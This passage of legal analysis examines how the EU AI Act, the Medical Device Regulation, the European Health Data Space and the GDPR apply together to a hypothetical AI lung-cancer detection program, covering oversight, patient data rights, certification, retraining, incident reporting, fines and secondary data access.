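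These duties overlap, though some design choices create tension between them. A manufacturer can obey both laws, often with the same design feature.

### Whether oversight makes patients safer

The human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the AI Act can be compatible with other rules and still mostly add paperwork, because it improves safety only if clinicians notice wrong outputs and act on them.

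A radiologist's power to override the lung software helps more with false alarms than with missed cancers. If the software marks a harmless scar as a possible cancer, the radiologist can look at the spot and reject the finding. But the radiologist will find a cancer the software missed only by examining the whole scan independently, which uses up much of the time the software was meant to save.

A hospital can respond by changing the order of work. For example, radiologists could read each scan before seeing the software's marks, so that the absence of marks cannot influence their first reading. Article 14 allows the company to specify this kind of measure, and the hospital would then have to organise it. A hospital that bought the software to shorten its waiting list may not welcome the extra work.

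The manufacturer could also measure oversight by giving radiologists scans with deliberately wrong outputs, including false marks and missed cancers, and counting how many they correct. Repeating the test with a different screen design would show whether the design helps. Article 9 of the AI Act requires testing to identify the most suitable safeguards, using metrics and thresholds set in advance, and the MDR's duty to reduce use errors also supports this approach.

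Neither law sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. However, Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a notified body could reasonably ask for evidence of how many errors overseers catch. Without that evidence, a company has shown that a radiologist can overrule its software, but not that radiologists do so when it is wrong. Whether Article 14 improves safety in practice depends on how clinicians behave, so the legal texts cannot settle it. This does not affect the findings on conflict, since a company must comply with Article 14 either way.

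### One set of instructions for two readers

The second possible conflict is about whom the instructions address. The MDR defines a user as any health professional or lay person who uses a device, and the instructions it requires mainly address that person. The AI Act's instructions address the deployer, which is the hospital. The MDCG warns that the two terms are not interchangeable.

The same sentence can therefore have different legal effects. Suppose the company instructs radiologists to examine the whole scan before viewing the software's marks. This is a safety precaution for the radiologist, but it also becomes a duty for the hospital, which must ensure under Article 26 that its staff follow the instructions. The hospital may need to change its software settings and give radiologists more time for each scan.

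Manufacturers have a reason to write their instructions defensively. A company could require two senior radiologists for every scan and blame the hospital when something goes wrong. The AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation both limit this by requiring the company to reduce risks through design before it relies on instructions. Hospitals are also unlikely to buy software that needs more staff than it saves. Article 26(3) of the AI Act leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources for oversight, so the company should describe what the overseer must achieve rather than prescribe a rota.

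The length of the instructions is a smaller problem. Article 13 requires them to be "concise" and "complete", and the company must also include the warnings and remaining risks that the MDR requires. It can write a short part for radiologists and a longer one for the hospital's managers and technicians, covering staffing, hardware and logs. The hospital must also use the Article 13 information for its data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's formal review of risky data processing, so its data protection officer is another reader.

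These duties also overlap rather than conflict, though there is some tension over cost and length. Under Munzer's analysis, duties that bind different parties cannot conflict. The company can meet its own duties under both laws in one document.

The overlap may shrink because the new Article 2(13) of the AI Act requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 on limiting certain requirements where a product law such as the MDR protects people at least as well. The Commission can use this power to limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, but not Article 26, so it could reduce the manufacturer's duties but not the hospital's.

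### When a patient hides part of the record

Patients' control over their records may create a third conflict. Under Article 8 of *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 on the European Health Data Space* (2025), patients can restrict doctors' access to all or parts of their key health data. Recital 17 gives mental health, sexual health and abortions as examples of what they may want to keep private. The system must warn patients that hiding data could affect their care, and it must not show doctors that a patient has hidden anything.

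The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026) describes the restriction as applying to doctors who use the EHDS access services. On that reading, the radiologist can still see the CT scan their own hospital has just taken, but an earlier scan from another hospital may be missing. That can matter because a spot that has not changed for three years is much less worrying than a new one.

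Suppose a later version of the lung software compares the new scan with earlier ones. The patient has hidden a 2028 scan that shows the same spot, so the program reports the spot as a new growth. The radiologist cannot correct the mistake, because the radiologist also cannot see the earlier scan or tell that it exists. The patient may undergo an unnecessary biopsy.

The hospital does not breach Article 26 by using the incomplete record, because its duty on input data applies only as far as it controls those data. The company, however, has to plan for missing data. Hidden records are a foreseeable circumstance that can make the software less accurate, so the instructions should mention them. The MDR's order of safeguards also requires a better design where possible. The program could report "no earlier scan available" and use the word "new" only when it has an earlier scan to compare.

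The company can state on every result that earlier records may be incomplete without revealing anything about a particular patient. A notice that appeared only when a patient had hidden something would reveal to the doctor what Article 8 of the EHDS is meant to keep secret. Neither Article 14 of the AI Act nor the MDR expressly requires such a targeted warning. If a notified body demanded one, the company would face a strict conflict, but the general notice avoids it.

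Radiologists can also ask every patient whether they have had earlier scans elsewhere. Under Article 8, the doctor cannot see the restriction, but the patient can still mention it.

In an emergency, Article 11(5) allows doctors to access restricted data when necessary to protect the patient's vital interests. The system must log the access so that the patient can see it. The European Commission gives the example of an unconscious patient in an emergency room. A routine lung scan would rarely qualify, since the doctor can normally ask the patient.

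Article 10 of the EHDS Regulation lets Member States offer patients a complete opt-out from its access services, and recital 18 accepts that a country may rule out overriding the opt-out even in an emergency. Software sold across the EU should therefore not depend on emergency access.

A patient's right to hide records is in tension with human oversight because it can defeat part of the purpose of oversight, but the hospital and the manufacturer can still obey all three laws. Lawmakers accepted this risk knowingly. Recital 17 of the EHDS Regulation acknowledges that restrictions could have life-threatening consequences, and it makes patients responsible for the fact that doctors cannot use the hidden data. A manufacturer would therefore have little chance of persuading a court that its general safety duties override Article 8 of that regulation.

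### A finding that reaches the patient too early

Patients' right to read their own records can also conflict with human oversight. Article 3 of the EHDS gives patients access to key data immediately after the data are registered in the record system, and registration can include data that a device collects. If the lung software writes its findings straight into the record, a patient could read "possible lung cancer" on a phone before any radiologist has looked at the scan. Even if the radiologist then rejected the finding, the patient would already have had the shock of reading it.

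Article 3(3) lets Member States delay access for a limited time, until a health professional can explain serious news properly. Even without national rules, the hospital can avoid the problem by keeping the software's output as a draft in the radiology department until a radiologist approves it for the record. This arrangement fits the EHDS better than recording findings that no professional has checked, because Article 13 requires the record to identify the health professional and the provider behind each entry.

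### When patients must learn that a hospital uses AI

The instructions required by the AI Act are for the hospital, and Article 13 does not require anyone to pass the information on to patients. Two other provisions concern people affected by an AI system, but neither normally covers the lung software.

Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026, regardless of a product's risk class. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude cases where a person sees the output without being able to interact with the system, or receives it from someone else. A patient who hears the result from a radiologist has therefore not interacted with the software. The radiologist does not need a notice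 either, because the guidelines treat the use of AI as obvious in tools intended only for properly trained health professionals.

Under Article 50(1), a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms before an appointment must identify itself as AI by the first interaction at the latest. The European Commission does not accept a disclosure that appears only in the terms and conditions, and in its guidelines it lists health advice among the riskier contexts where periodic reminders are likely to be necessary. Article 50(1) does not apply to replies that a nurse properly reviews and sends as the patient's main contact, but it still applies if human review is merely possible.

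Two other parts of Article 50 can affect clinical products. Providers of generative AI, such as tools that draft reports, may have to mark the text in machine-readable form, with exceptions for standard editing and for tools that do not substantially alter the input. Deployers of systems that sort people by biometric data must inform those people. This duty could apply to a tool that infers disease stages from patients' gait if a court treated it as biometric categorisation.

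Article 26(11) contains the broader duty to inform patients. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but only if the system is "referred to in Annex III". A hospital that uses AI to rank patients in its emergency department must therefore inform them, though it has no such duty when AI helps diagnose a patient's cancer. On the stronger reading of the dates, the duty applies from 2 December 2027. According to the European Commission, a deployer can combine this information with an Article 50 notice.

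The MDCG concludes that the MDR and the AI Act together keep users, deployers and patients adequately informed. This is convincing for hospitals and doctors but too generous for patients. A patient with lung cancer could go through diagnosis and treatment without the AI Act requiring anyone to mention the AI software. The EHDS access log would not necessarily reveal its use, because the log has to show which provider or person opened the data and when, but not whether they used AI to read them.

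National rules on informed consent and the GDPR's information duties may still require the hospital to tell patients more, and the AI Act leaves the GDPR's duties intact. No provision stops a hospital from telling every patient about the software, for example in its admission papers, so the gap is not a conflict.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

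The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, apart from those for critical infrastructure. The lung software is high-risk through Article 6(1) and the MDR, so its patients do not have this right, however serious the diagnosis. This is probably because Annex III mostly concerns institutions that decide about people, such as employers, banks and welfare offices, while the product route deals mainly with physical safety. The distinction works less well in hospitals, where a patient whom a triage program ranks too low can demand an explanation but a patient whose cancer the lung software missed cannot.

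When triage software is also a medical device, the better view is that patients keep both the right to notice under Article 26(11) and the right to an explanation under Article 86, because the software is still on the Annex III list. Their position is less certain than it would be if the software were not a device, because the MDCG states that "Annex I alone should prevail" where Annexes I and III both apply. As a general rule, that would remove both rights. However, the statement answers a question about conformity assessment, and the July 2026 amendments put a rule on that point into Article 43(3) without extending it to patients' rights.

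The GDPR may offer the lung patient another route, because it gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. In *SCHUFA* (2023, case C-634/21), which concerned a German credit agency, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A patient could argue by analogy that a diagnosis is automated when the radiologist approves whatever the software reports. It is uncertain whether a court would extend a ruling on credit scores to medical diagnosis. A hospital whose radiologists really examine the scans has a good answer to this argument, and logs of the software findings they rejected would help to prove that they do.

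## Certification, model updates and incident reports

The maker of the lung software has to prove compliance before the first sale, and sometimes again when it changes the software. If the software harms a patient, the maker has to notify the authorities within days. The MDR and the AI Act both have rules for all three situations, and the EHDS has its own rules for record systems.

### One assessment for two laws

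Medical devices have no separate AI certification. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, the company follows the MDR procedure for its device class, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements during that procedure: the technical requirements of Articles 8 to 15, the quality management system of Article 17 and parts of the AI Act's own procedure for notified bodies. The parts that now apply to devices are in *Annex VII*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act.

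| Point of Annex VII | What the notified body does |
|---|---|
| 3 | Approves the quality system, and examines any planned change to it or to the list of AI systems it covers |
| 4.3 | Examines the technical documentation, with access to the training data where necessary |
| 4.4 | Demands more evidence or tests, and runs its own tests if the company's are unsatisfactory |
| 4.5 | Obtains access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after all other reasonable means have failed |
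| 4.6, fifth paragraph | Explains what is wrong with inadequate training data; the company must then retrain the system before it applies again |
| 5 | Audits the quality system periodically, with access to the premises where the company develops the system |

The 2024 version of Article 43(3) omitted points 3 and 5 and did not mention Article 17. The MDCG's joint guidance of 2025 therefore lists only the points on technical documentation, and a company could have argued that no outside body had to approve its AI quality system. Recital 18 of the amending act calls the addition of these provisions a technical correction, but the change gives notified bodies more to check.

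Article 43(3) does not include the paragraphs of Annex VII on the AI Act's own certificate, so the company receives only its MDR certificate. It signs a single EU declaration of conformity for both laws.

The notified body might not read every product's file before it issues the certificate. The MDR requires it to examine at least one representative device per category in class IIa, and one per generic device group in class IIb. According to the MDCG, the same sampling rules apply to AI devices. If a company sold five class IIa imaging programs in one category, the notified body might check the training data of only one before certifying all five, and sample the others in later years.

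In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues criticise the Act's reliance on product law. They argue that the resulting risk classification neglects AI-specific risks, and they question whether some of the procedures suit AI systems. Sampling gives their criticism some support, because a notified body can learn a lot about one bandage by testing a similar one, but much less about one program's training data by examining another's.

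### Which notified bodies may check AI

A notified body designated under the MDR may assess the AI Act's requirements only if its national authority has checked, as part of the MDR notification, that it meets four paragraphs of Article 31 of the AI Act. These paragraphs cover its independence from the companies it assesses and its competence, including staff who understand AI and data. A notified body that has specialised in heart valves may have to hire people before it can assess the lung software.

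These notified bodies must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The new Annex XIV sorts designations by code. To assess the lung software, a notified body would need the codes for AI in medical devices (AIP 0111) and for systems that process images and video (AIH 0204). If a later version used a generative model to draft the radiologist's report, the notified body would presumably also need AIH 0301.

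It is unclear whether a notified body that applied on time can keep assessing AI while it waits for a decision. According to recital 18, its interim power to do so lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end around the application deadline, about six months before the device duties start on 2 August 2028. On this reading, a notified body could lose that power just when manufacturers need it most. Recital 43 and Annex XIV support this reading because they reserve AI assessments for designated bodies.

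But Article 43(3) sets only a deadline for applying, not an end date for the power, and a recital cannot override an article. The better view is that a notified body that applies on time keeps its power until the authority decides. Otherwise the transitional rule would expire before the duties it was meant to prepare for took effect. A company should still ask its notified body about the status of the application before signing a contract for 2028.

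### Capacity and standards in late 2026

In the second half of 2028, notified bodies will have to finish the MDR certificates for the remaining older devices while they begin compulsory AI assessments. Only about fifty notified bodies held an MDR designation in 2025. In its proposal to revise the MDR, the European Commission names their limited capacity as one reason patients risked losing access to important devices. Lawmakers responded to that risk by giving devices certified under the older directives more time, until the end of 2027 or 2028 depending on their risk class.

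Harmonised standards would make these assessments faster. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law, but only after the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The first draft standard for the AI Act to reach public consultation was prEN 18286 on quality management, issued on 30 October 2025. According to the law firm CMS's commentary, *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the draft turns Article 17 into controls that companies can implement and audit.

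The German technology association VDE describes another planned standard, prEN 18285, which would set out assessment phases for notified bodies and list the evidence they need for each requirement. The standard follows Annex VII, which applies only in part to medical devices, so it will not fit the lung software exactly.

In July 2026 lawmakers instructed the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together "without undue delay", but set no date for finishing them. The company therefore cannot rely on having a joint standard by August 2028. If there is none, Article 17 of the AI Act requires the company to document the other means it uses to ensure compliance. Each notified body has to decide whether those means are good enough, so two bodies could reach different conclusions about the same evidence.

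### One quality system and one risk file

Article 17(3) of the AI Act lets the company put the Act's quality rules into the quality system it already runs under the MDR. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists thirteen aspects the system must cover. Several closely match items on the MDR's list, such as a strategy for regulatory compliance, resource management and procedures for reporting incidents. The main addition is data management, which includes how the company collects, labels, filters and stores data.

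The lawyer Erik Vollebregt's view that the two quality systems are completely different therefore seems too strong. His view is more persuasive on data management, where a manufacturer may have to write new procedures and train its auditors. The draft *prEN 18286* also defines quality as compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers, so a company cannot assume that a quality system built to it also meets the MDR.

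Article 9(10) allows the same combination for risk management. The company can keep one risk file, but it needs to look for more kinds of risk, because Article 9 covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. If the lung software finds fewer cancers in women than in men, the missed cancers are a safety risk and the difference between the sexes may be discrimination.

The company could close the accuracy gap between men and women by making the program less accurate for men, but this would breach the MDR's duty to reduce risks as far as possible. The AI Act does not require the company to equalise results this way, so the company can comply with both laws by improving the results for women.

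The company can also combine its plans for monitoring the product after sale. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for the AI Act's plan.

### Self-declaration under the EHDS

The maker of an EHR system does not need a notified body. Before the first sale, it runs the system's two standard components through a digital testing environment and puts the results into its technical documentation. Components that pass are presumed to comply with the regulation. The maker then signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

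The MDR notified body may examine the lung software's connection to hospital record systems for safety, but it has no role in the proof that Article 27 of the EHDS requires for that connection. Because the CE marking carries the notified body's number, a hospital could wrongly assume that the body has also checked compliance with the EHDS.

The two procedures can clash over timing. Suppose the Commission changes the common data format and sets a date for using it. The company must update its connection, but a change that could affect safety may first need its notified body's approval. If the approval comes late, the company cannot lawfully release the update or truthfully claim that the old version is compatible. It can avoid a breach by suspending the claim until it has approval, although hospitals may stop buying in the meantime. The Commission could reduce this tension by leaving enough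 time between publishing a format and requiring it.

### Retraining the software to correct poorer results in women

Suppose the company certifies version 1 under both laws in 2029. Monitoring later shows that the program finds 93 of 100 cancers in men but only 85 of 100 in women, who were underrepresented in the training scans. The company retrains the model on more scans of women. Version 2 finds 93 of 100 cancers in men and 91 in women, and its intended purpose is unchanged.

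Article 20 of the AI Act requires a provider to act immediately if it has reason to think that its system does not comply. But if the update needs the notified body's approval, the provider cannot send it to hospitals until that approval is given. The two rules do not strictly conflict, because Article 20 also lets the provider withdraw, disable or recall the system. While the notified body examines version 2, the provider can warn hospitals about the weaker results and, if the danger is serious, switch the program off for women's scans. The tension is still serious, because a hospital that keeps using version 1 will miss cancers that version 2 would have found.

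Four provisions determine what a change to the software triggers.

| Provision | Which products it covers | Type of change | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDR, Annex IX, point 4.10 | Devices with an individual certificate for their technical documentation | Could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use | The notified body must approve the change |
| MDR, Article 120 | Devices still sold under a certificate from the older directives | Significant change in design or intended purpose | The device loses its transitional period |
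| AI Act, Articles 3(23) and 43(4) | High-risk AI systems that have passed a conformity assessment | Unplanned, and affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | The system needs a new assessment |
| AI Act, Article 111(2) | High-risk AI systems first sold before the high-risk duties began | Significant change in design | The system loses its exemption |

The terms "significant change" and "substantial change" are easy to confuse. The notified body TÜV Rheinland says in its form for reporting changes that it does not distinguish between them, yet it refers manufacturers to Article 120 for significant changes, and to the MDR as a whole and a 2014 guidance document for substantial ones. The MDR's test lacks detailed guidance of its own. In *Reporting of Design Changes to Notified Bodies (Annex IX, Article 4.10)*, a question on an industry forum, Aaronsohn asked for MDR-specific advice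 after being told to use a document written for the older directives.

Retraining clearly affects performance, so if the lung software is in class III, the MDR requires the notified body to approve version 2 before the company releases it. Class IIb software normally has no individual certificate. Its maker reports substantial changes to the quality system or the range of devices, and the notified body decides whether to carry out further checks. The dispute over the software's class also affects how quickly the company can release an update.

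Under the AI Act, the company has to consider whether the retraining is a "substantial modification". *Article 3* defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's technical requirements or modifies the intended purpose. Even an improvement can affect compliance, because the notified body approved version 1 on the basis of different training data and accuracy figures. *Recital 128* is broader, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. An unplanned retraining of the lung software would therefore probably require a new assessment.

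That assessment does not have to start from the beginning. For AI systems that go through the full Annex VII procedure, a notified body can approve some changes with a supplement to the existing certificate. Article 43(3) does not extend this option to medical devices, but the MDR has a similar one in point 4.10. Since devices follow the MDR procedure under Article 43(3), a notified body could reasonably accept an MDR supplement as the new assessment. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and the MDCG plans to examine how they apply to devices.

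**Planning the change in advance** could avoid a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* contains an exception for systems that "continue to learn" after sale, if the provider set out the changes in advance and the notified body assessed them. The lung software does not learn by itself in the hospital, so it falls outside the wording of this exception. But the definition in Article 3(23) excludes planned changes for all AI systems. The company could therefore include a retraining plan in its first application, which might state:

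- which kinds of scans it will add and which parts of the model will stay the same;
- which fixed set of test scans it will use for every new version;
- how accurate each version must be for men and for women before release;
- how it will restore the previous version if the results get worse.

According to the MDCG, a change planned in this way should not count as a change to the certified device under the MDR either. This is the most useful part of its guidance for makers of AI software, but also one of the least legally secure, because the MDR contains no such exception, the guidance is not binding, and the MDCG discusses planned changes only for systems that keep learning. The company should ask its notified body to confirm in writing that the plan covers retraining under both laws.

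If the company first sold version 1 in June 2028, Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts that version from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Recital 177 treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The company could not treat retraining as a planned change, because version 1 never had an AI Act assessment in which a notified body could have approved the plan. Retraining would therefore probably end the exemption, and version 2 would have to meet all the high-risk requirements.

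The exemption thus gives the company a reason to leave the poorer results for women uncorrected. The MDR limits this incentive because it still requires the company to correct an unsafe device. If the MDR requires the retraining, the company cannot refuse on the grounds that it would lose its AI Act exemption, because Article 111(2) is a permission it can give up. Version 2 then has to comply with both laws, which is expensive but possible.

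For software certified under both the MDR and the AI Act, each law separately determines whether the notified body must review an update, and the company must follow the stricter result. Neither law prohibits a change that the other requires.

### One missed cancer, several deadlines

On 1 March 2032, a hospital tells the company that a patient has died of lung cancer. Two years earlier, the software had failed to mark a tumour that is clearly visible on her scan, and the radiologist had missed it too.

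The MDR, adopted in 2017, bases its deadlines for reporting incidents on the degree of harm. The AI Act sets similar deadlines, but they apply only in part to medical devices.

| Law | What must be reported | Latest deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| MDR, Article 87 | Serious public health threat | 2 days |
| | Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
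| AI Act, Article 73, for medical devices | Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 days for a "widespread infringement" |
| EHDS, Article 44 | Serious incident involving an EHR system | 3 days |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach | 72 hours |

Under the MDR, the company must report the death as soon as it suspects a link with the software, and by 11 March at the latest. It can send an incomplete report first and add the details later. Article 87(7) requires a report within the deadline even if the company is unsure whether the incident is reportable. It might be unsure, for example, because the instructions state that the software finds only about nine in ten cancers, so the software may have worked as described. If such cases are common and well documented, the authorities can agree to periodic summaries in place of individual reports.

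The AI Act does not require a second report of a death already reported under the Medical Device Regulation. Article 73(10), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 73*, limits the reporting duty for medical devices to breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. This removes most duplicate reporting under the two laws.

On 20 March, the company's investigation shows that the program misses more cancers in women than in men at hospitals in France, Germany and Spain. A difference in accuracy is not automatically unlawful discrimination. But the AI Act requires providers to look for biases that may lead to discrimination, and a company that failed to do so would struggle to deny breaching a fundamental rights obligation. It would then have until 4 April to report the problem to the designated authority in each country.

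The deadline could also be much shorter. Under Article 3(61), an infringement can be widespread if the same operator harms people's collective interests in the same way in at least three Member States at the same time. If the bias qualifies, Article 73(3) requires a report by 22 March, which could give the company less time to report the bias than it had to report the death. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system, which is a good reason to report a suspected pattern before lawyers have settled how to classify it.

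The EHDS deadline applies if the fault lies in the record system. If the lung software had marked the tumour but the hospital's record system lost the finding, the maker of the record system would have three days to report the incident. The lung software's maker would not have this duty if its product is only a connected device, though it may still have to report under the MDR if its side of the connection contributed to the loss. If the fault also led to the loss of personal data, the hospital, as controller, would normally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless a risk to the people concerned is unlikely.

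These duties partly overlap, and none prevents the company from complying with another. The main difficulty is that the reports go to different authorities on different forms. A report that meets the shortest deadline does not satisfy the other duties, so the company should list every possible recipient in its incident procedure.

The MDR and the AI Act also forbid the company from changing the software during its investigation in a way that could hide the cause, unless it has informed the authorities first. This can delay an urgent correction. The company can avoid most of the delay by keeping an exact copy of the faulty version, its parameters and its logs.

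If the company then releases version 2 to prevent further deaths, the release is itself a "field safety corrective action". The company must report it to the authorities in advance, except in urgent cases, and send hospitals a notice that explains the defect without playing down the risk. When several countries are affected, their device authorities coordinate their assessment, normally led by the authority in the country where the manufacturer is based. Article 73 of the AI Act has no equivalent arrangement, so national authorities could assess the same bias differently.

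### Several fines for one failure

If the company knows for a year about a security flaw that lets outsiders read patient records and delete findings, and does nothing, it may breach the security requirements of the MDR, the AI Act and the GDPR. The device authority could impose fines under the MDR and the AI Act, and the data protection authority could impose them under the GDPR.

Article 50 of the Charter forbids trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence (*ne bis in idem*). The leading case on fines from different regulators is *bpost* (2022, case C-117/20). The Belgian postal regulator had fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million for discriminatory discounts. Before a court annulled that fine, the competition authority fined bpost about €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position through the same pricing system.

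The CJEU held that two proceedings concern the same offence if the material facts are identical, even if the two laws protect different interests. A second proceeding then limits the right in Article 50. Such a limit can still be lawful if the two laws pursue different legitimate aims and the following conditions are met:

- Clear and precise rules make it possible to predict which conduct can lead to two proceedings, and that the authorities will coordinate.
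- The authorities conduct the proceedings in a sufficiently coordinated way and close together in time.
- The penalties taken together match the seriousness of the offences.

The ne bis in idem principle, which bars a second prosecution or punishment for the same conduct, applies only to criminal penalties. Under EU law, whether a fine counts as criminal depends on its purpose and severity as well as its label, so fines of up to €15 million under the AI Act or €20 million under the GDPR could well qualify. The protection begins only after a final decision on the merits, so two authorities can investigate at the same time.

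The security flaw would probably count as one set of facts, since the company left it unfixed throughout. Fines under both the AI Act and the GDPR could still be lawful, because the AI Act concerns product safety and the GDPR concerns the protection of personal data. Article 99 of the AI Act helps authorities coordinate by requiring them to consider fines that others have already imposed for the same act. Recital 32 of the 2026 amending act contains a similar instruction for AI on very large online platforms.

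The MDR leaves fines to national law, which makes it harder to predict how an MDR fine would combine with the others. A device authority that wants to punish breaches of both the MDR and the AI Act should do so in one decision. If a data protection authority starts a new case years after that decision becomes final, a court could annul its fine.

An authority could fine a company separately for failing to report a death and for failing to report a bias, even if one investigation uncovers both, because these are different omissions. It could also order the company to withdraw the software after any of these fines, because a withdrawal protects patients and is not a punishment.

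## Training and testing on health records obtained for secondary use

The lung software finds fewer cancers in women because too few of its training scans came from women. From 26 March 2029, its maker can apply for more scans under the EHDS. The maker will then have to convince a notified body that the new data are good enough, although it can study them only inside a closed computing environment and loses access to them when its permit ends.

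### Purposes, application and waiting time

Article 53 of the EHDS lists the purposes for which a health data access body may grant access. It reserves public health, policymaking and official statistics for public bodies. The company can rely on scientific research, the purpose that covers training algorithms. The research must contribute to public health or health technology assessment, or ensure high quality and safety in care, medicines or devices. It must also aim to benefit people such as patients and doctors. Recital 61 extends the term "scientific research" to privately funded research, so a for-profit company can qualify.

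Article 54 bans using the data for marketing or for decisions that harm people because of what their records contain. The company may still state the accuracy it measured on EHDS records, since the AI Act requires that figure in the instructions for use. But if it ran an extra analysis only to show hospitals that its program beats a rival's, the access body could treat the analysis as marketing and impose a fine from the upper tier.

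The application must name everyone who will see the data, explain the intended use, expected benefit and safeguards, and identify the company's legal basis under the GDPR. The access body publishes applications soon after they arrive, so competitors can learn what the company is working on. A company established outside the EU can apply only if its home country has joined the EU system or the Commission has confirmed that the country gives EU applicants comparable access. An American company would probably apply through a European subsidiary.

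The access body must supply anonymised data if they are enough for the applicant's purpose. A company that needs each patient's scan together with later biopsy results, age and sex can argue that they are not. If the access body agrees, the company receives pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Only the access body or a trusted third party holds the key that links the codes to people.

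| Step | Time limit | With extensions |
|---|---|---|
| The access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| The hospitals supply the data | 3 months | 6 months |
| The access body prepares the data and opens access | 2 months | Longer if the access body says so |
| Total | 8 months | 14 months or more |

If the company applied on the first possible day, it could start work between late November 2029 and late May 2030, or later if the scans needed a lot of preparation. One application can cover hospitals in several countries, but each country's access body makes its own decision.

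Many details are still to be settled in implementing acts, which the Commission must adopt by 26 March 2027. These acts will cover application forms, secure environments, dataset descriptions, a data quality label and HealthData@EU, the network that will connect the national systems. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/771* (2026) of 7 April set up the EHDS Board, where member states coordinate their practice. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft implementing regulation on minimum metadata elements* (2026) records a consultation on dataset descriptions that began a week later. A draft on HealthData@EU followed on 1 September, with feedback open until 29 September, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law.

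### Working in the secure environment

Under Article 73, only people named in the permit may enter the secure environment, each with a personal user identity. The environment must log who enters and what they do. The company may download only non-personal data, and the access body must review every download request.

The most detailed interpretation of these rules comes from TEHDAS2, a joint project of national health bodies, co-funded by the EU. In *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies*, Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2026) derive 18 requirements from Article 73 and conclude that the export limit is the only functional requirement that distinguishes an EHDS environment from other secure environments for sensitive research. The document is not binding, but they wrote it to inform the Commission's implementing act. TEHDAS's *Guideline on how to use data in a secure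 processing environment* (2025) is for people who will work in such an environment, and advises them to consult it while planning a project.

Lehväslaiho and colleagues object to logging everything researchers do, because they consider it a severe violation of the researchers' privacy and expect the logs to be too large to analyse. A maker of medical AI may find such logs more useful, since logs kept by an outside operator could help it prove to a notified body which data it used for each version of its model.

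The company has to state in its application what computing resources it needs, because a simple remote desktop cannot train a model on thousands of CT scans. Scans from different countries may be held in separate environments. The company could train the model in one environment and continue in the next, but nobody has settled whether each transfer of the model would count as an export. Lehväslaiho and colleagues offer only tentative requirements for this kind of computing. If at least two national contact points ask for it, the Commission may host one environment for data from several countries.

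A permit can last up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once by up to ten more. The data must be deleted within six months of the permit's expiry. The company must publish its results in anonymous form within 18 months of finishing its work in the environment, unless the access body grants more time.

Article 61(4) requires publication of the "results or output". This is unlikely to include the trained model, because Article 53 permits secondary use for developing products, and few companies would develop a product they had to give away. The company should still expect to publish unfavourable results, such as lower accuracy for women.

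### The data quality rules in the AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality criteria for three kinds of data: training data, from which the model learns; validation data, which developers use to adjust it; and testing data, which they use to measure its performance independently before sale. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must avoid errors and gaps "to the best extent possible". The data must also suit the patients and hospital setting for which the software is intended, including the country and, for the lung software, the type of scanner.

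The company must also manage the data properly, which includes recording where they came from and why they were first collected. The EHDS supplies some of this information through dataset catalogues and through the data quality and utility label, which is compulsory for datasets collected with public funding.

| Article 10 requirement | What the catalogue or label provides | What the company still has to do |
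|---|---|---|
| Origin and original purpose of the data | Source and main characteristics | Establish and document the original purpose |
| Labelling, cleaning and other preparation | Data dictionary and earlier modifications | Document its own labels and corrections |
| Examination for bias | Maturity of the hospital's checks, including checks for bias | Measure the software's accuracy in each relevant group |
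| Sufficient representativeness | Population coverage and, where applicable, representativity | Compare the records with the patients in its market |

The label does not prove compliance with Article 10. The Commission must take that article into account when it designs the label, but under recital 85 of the EHDS, even a dataset in the poorest class should remain available.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research and development before a product goes on the market, but developers must still follow other EU law. The EHDS and the GDPR therefore set the limits while the company trains its model. The company must meet the requirements of Article 10 when it seeks certification, but it cannot excuse a breach of its data permit by arguing that it needed better data to comply with Article 10.

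The MDR has no comparable list of criteria for training data. It requires sufficient clinical evidence, to which a well-designed test on EHDS records can contribute. The company must keep the test protocol and results with its technical documentation.

### Access for the notified body

Annex VII of the AI Act gives the notified body a right to see the training, validation and testing data. Article 61(2) of the EHDS forbids the company to show the data to third parties "not mentioned in the data permit". If the permit does not mention the notified body, a company that shows it the data breaches the EHDS, and one that refuses may not get its certificate.

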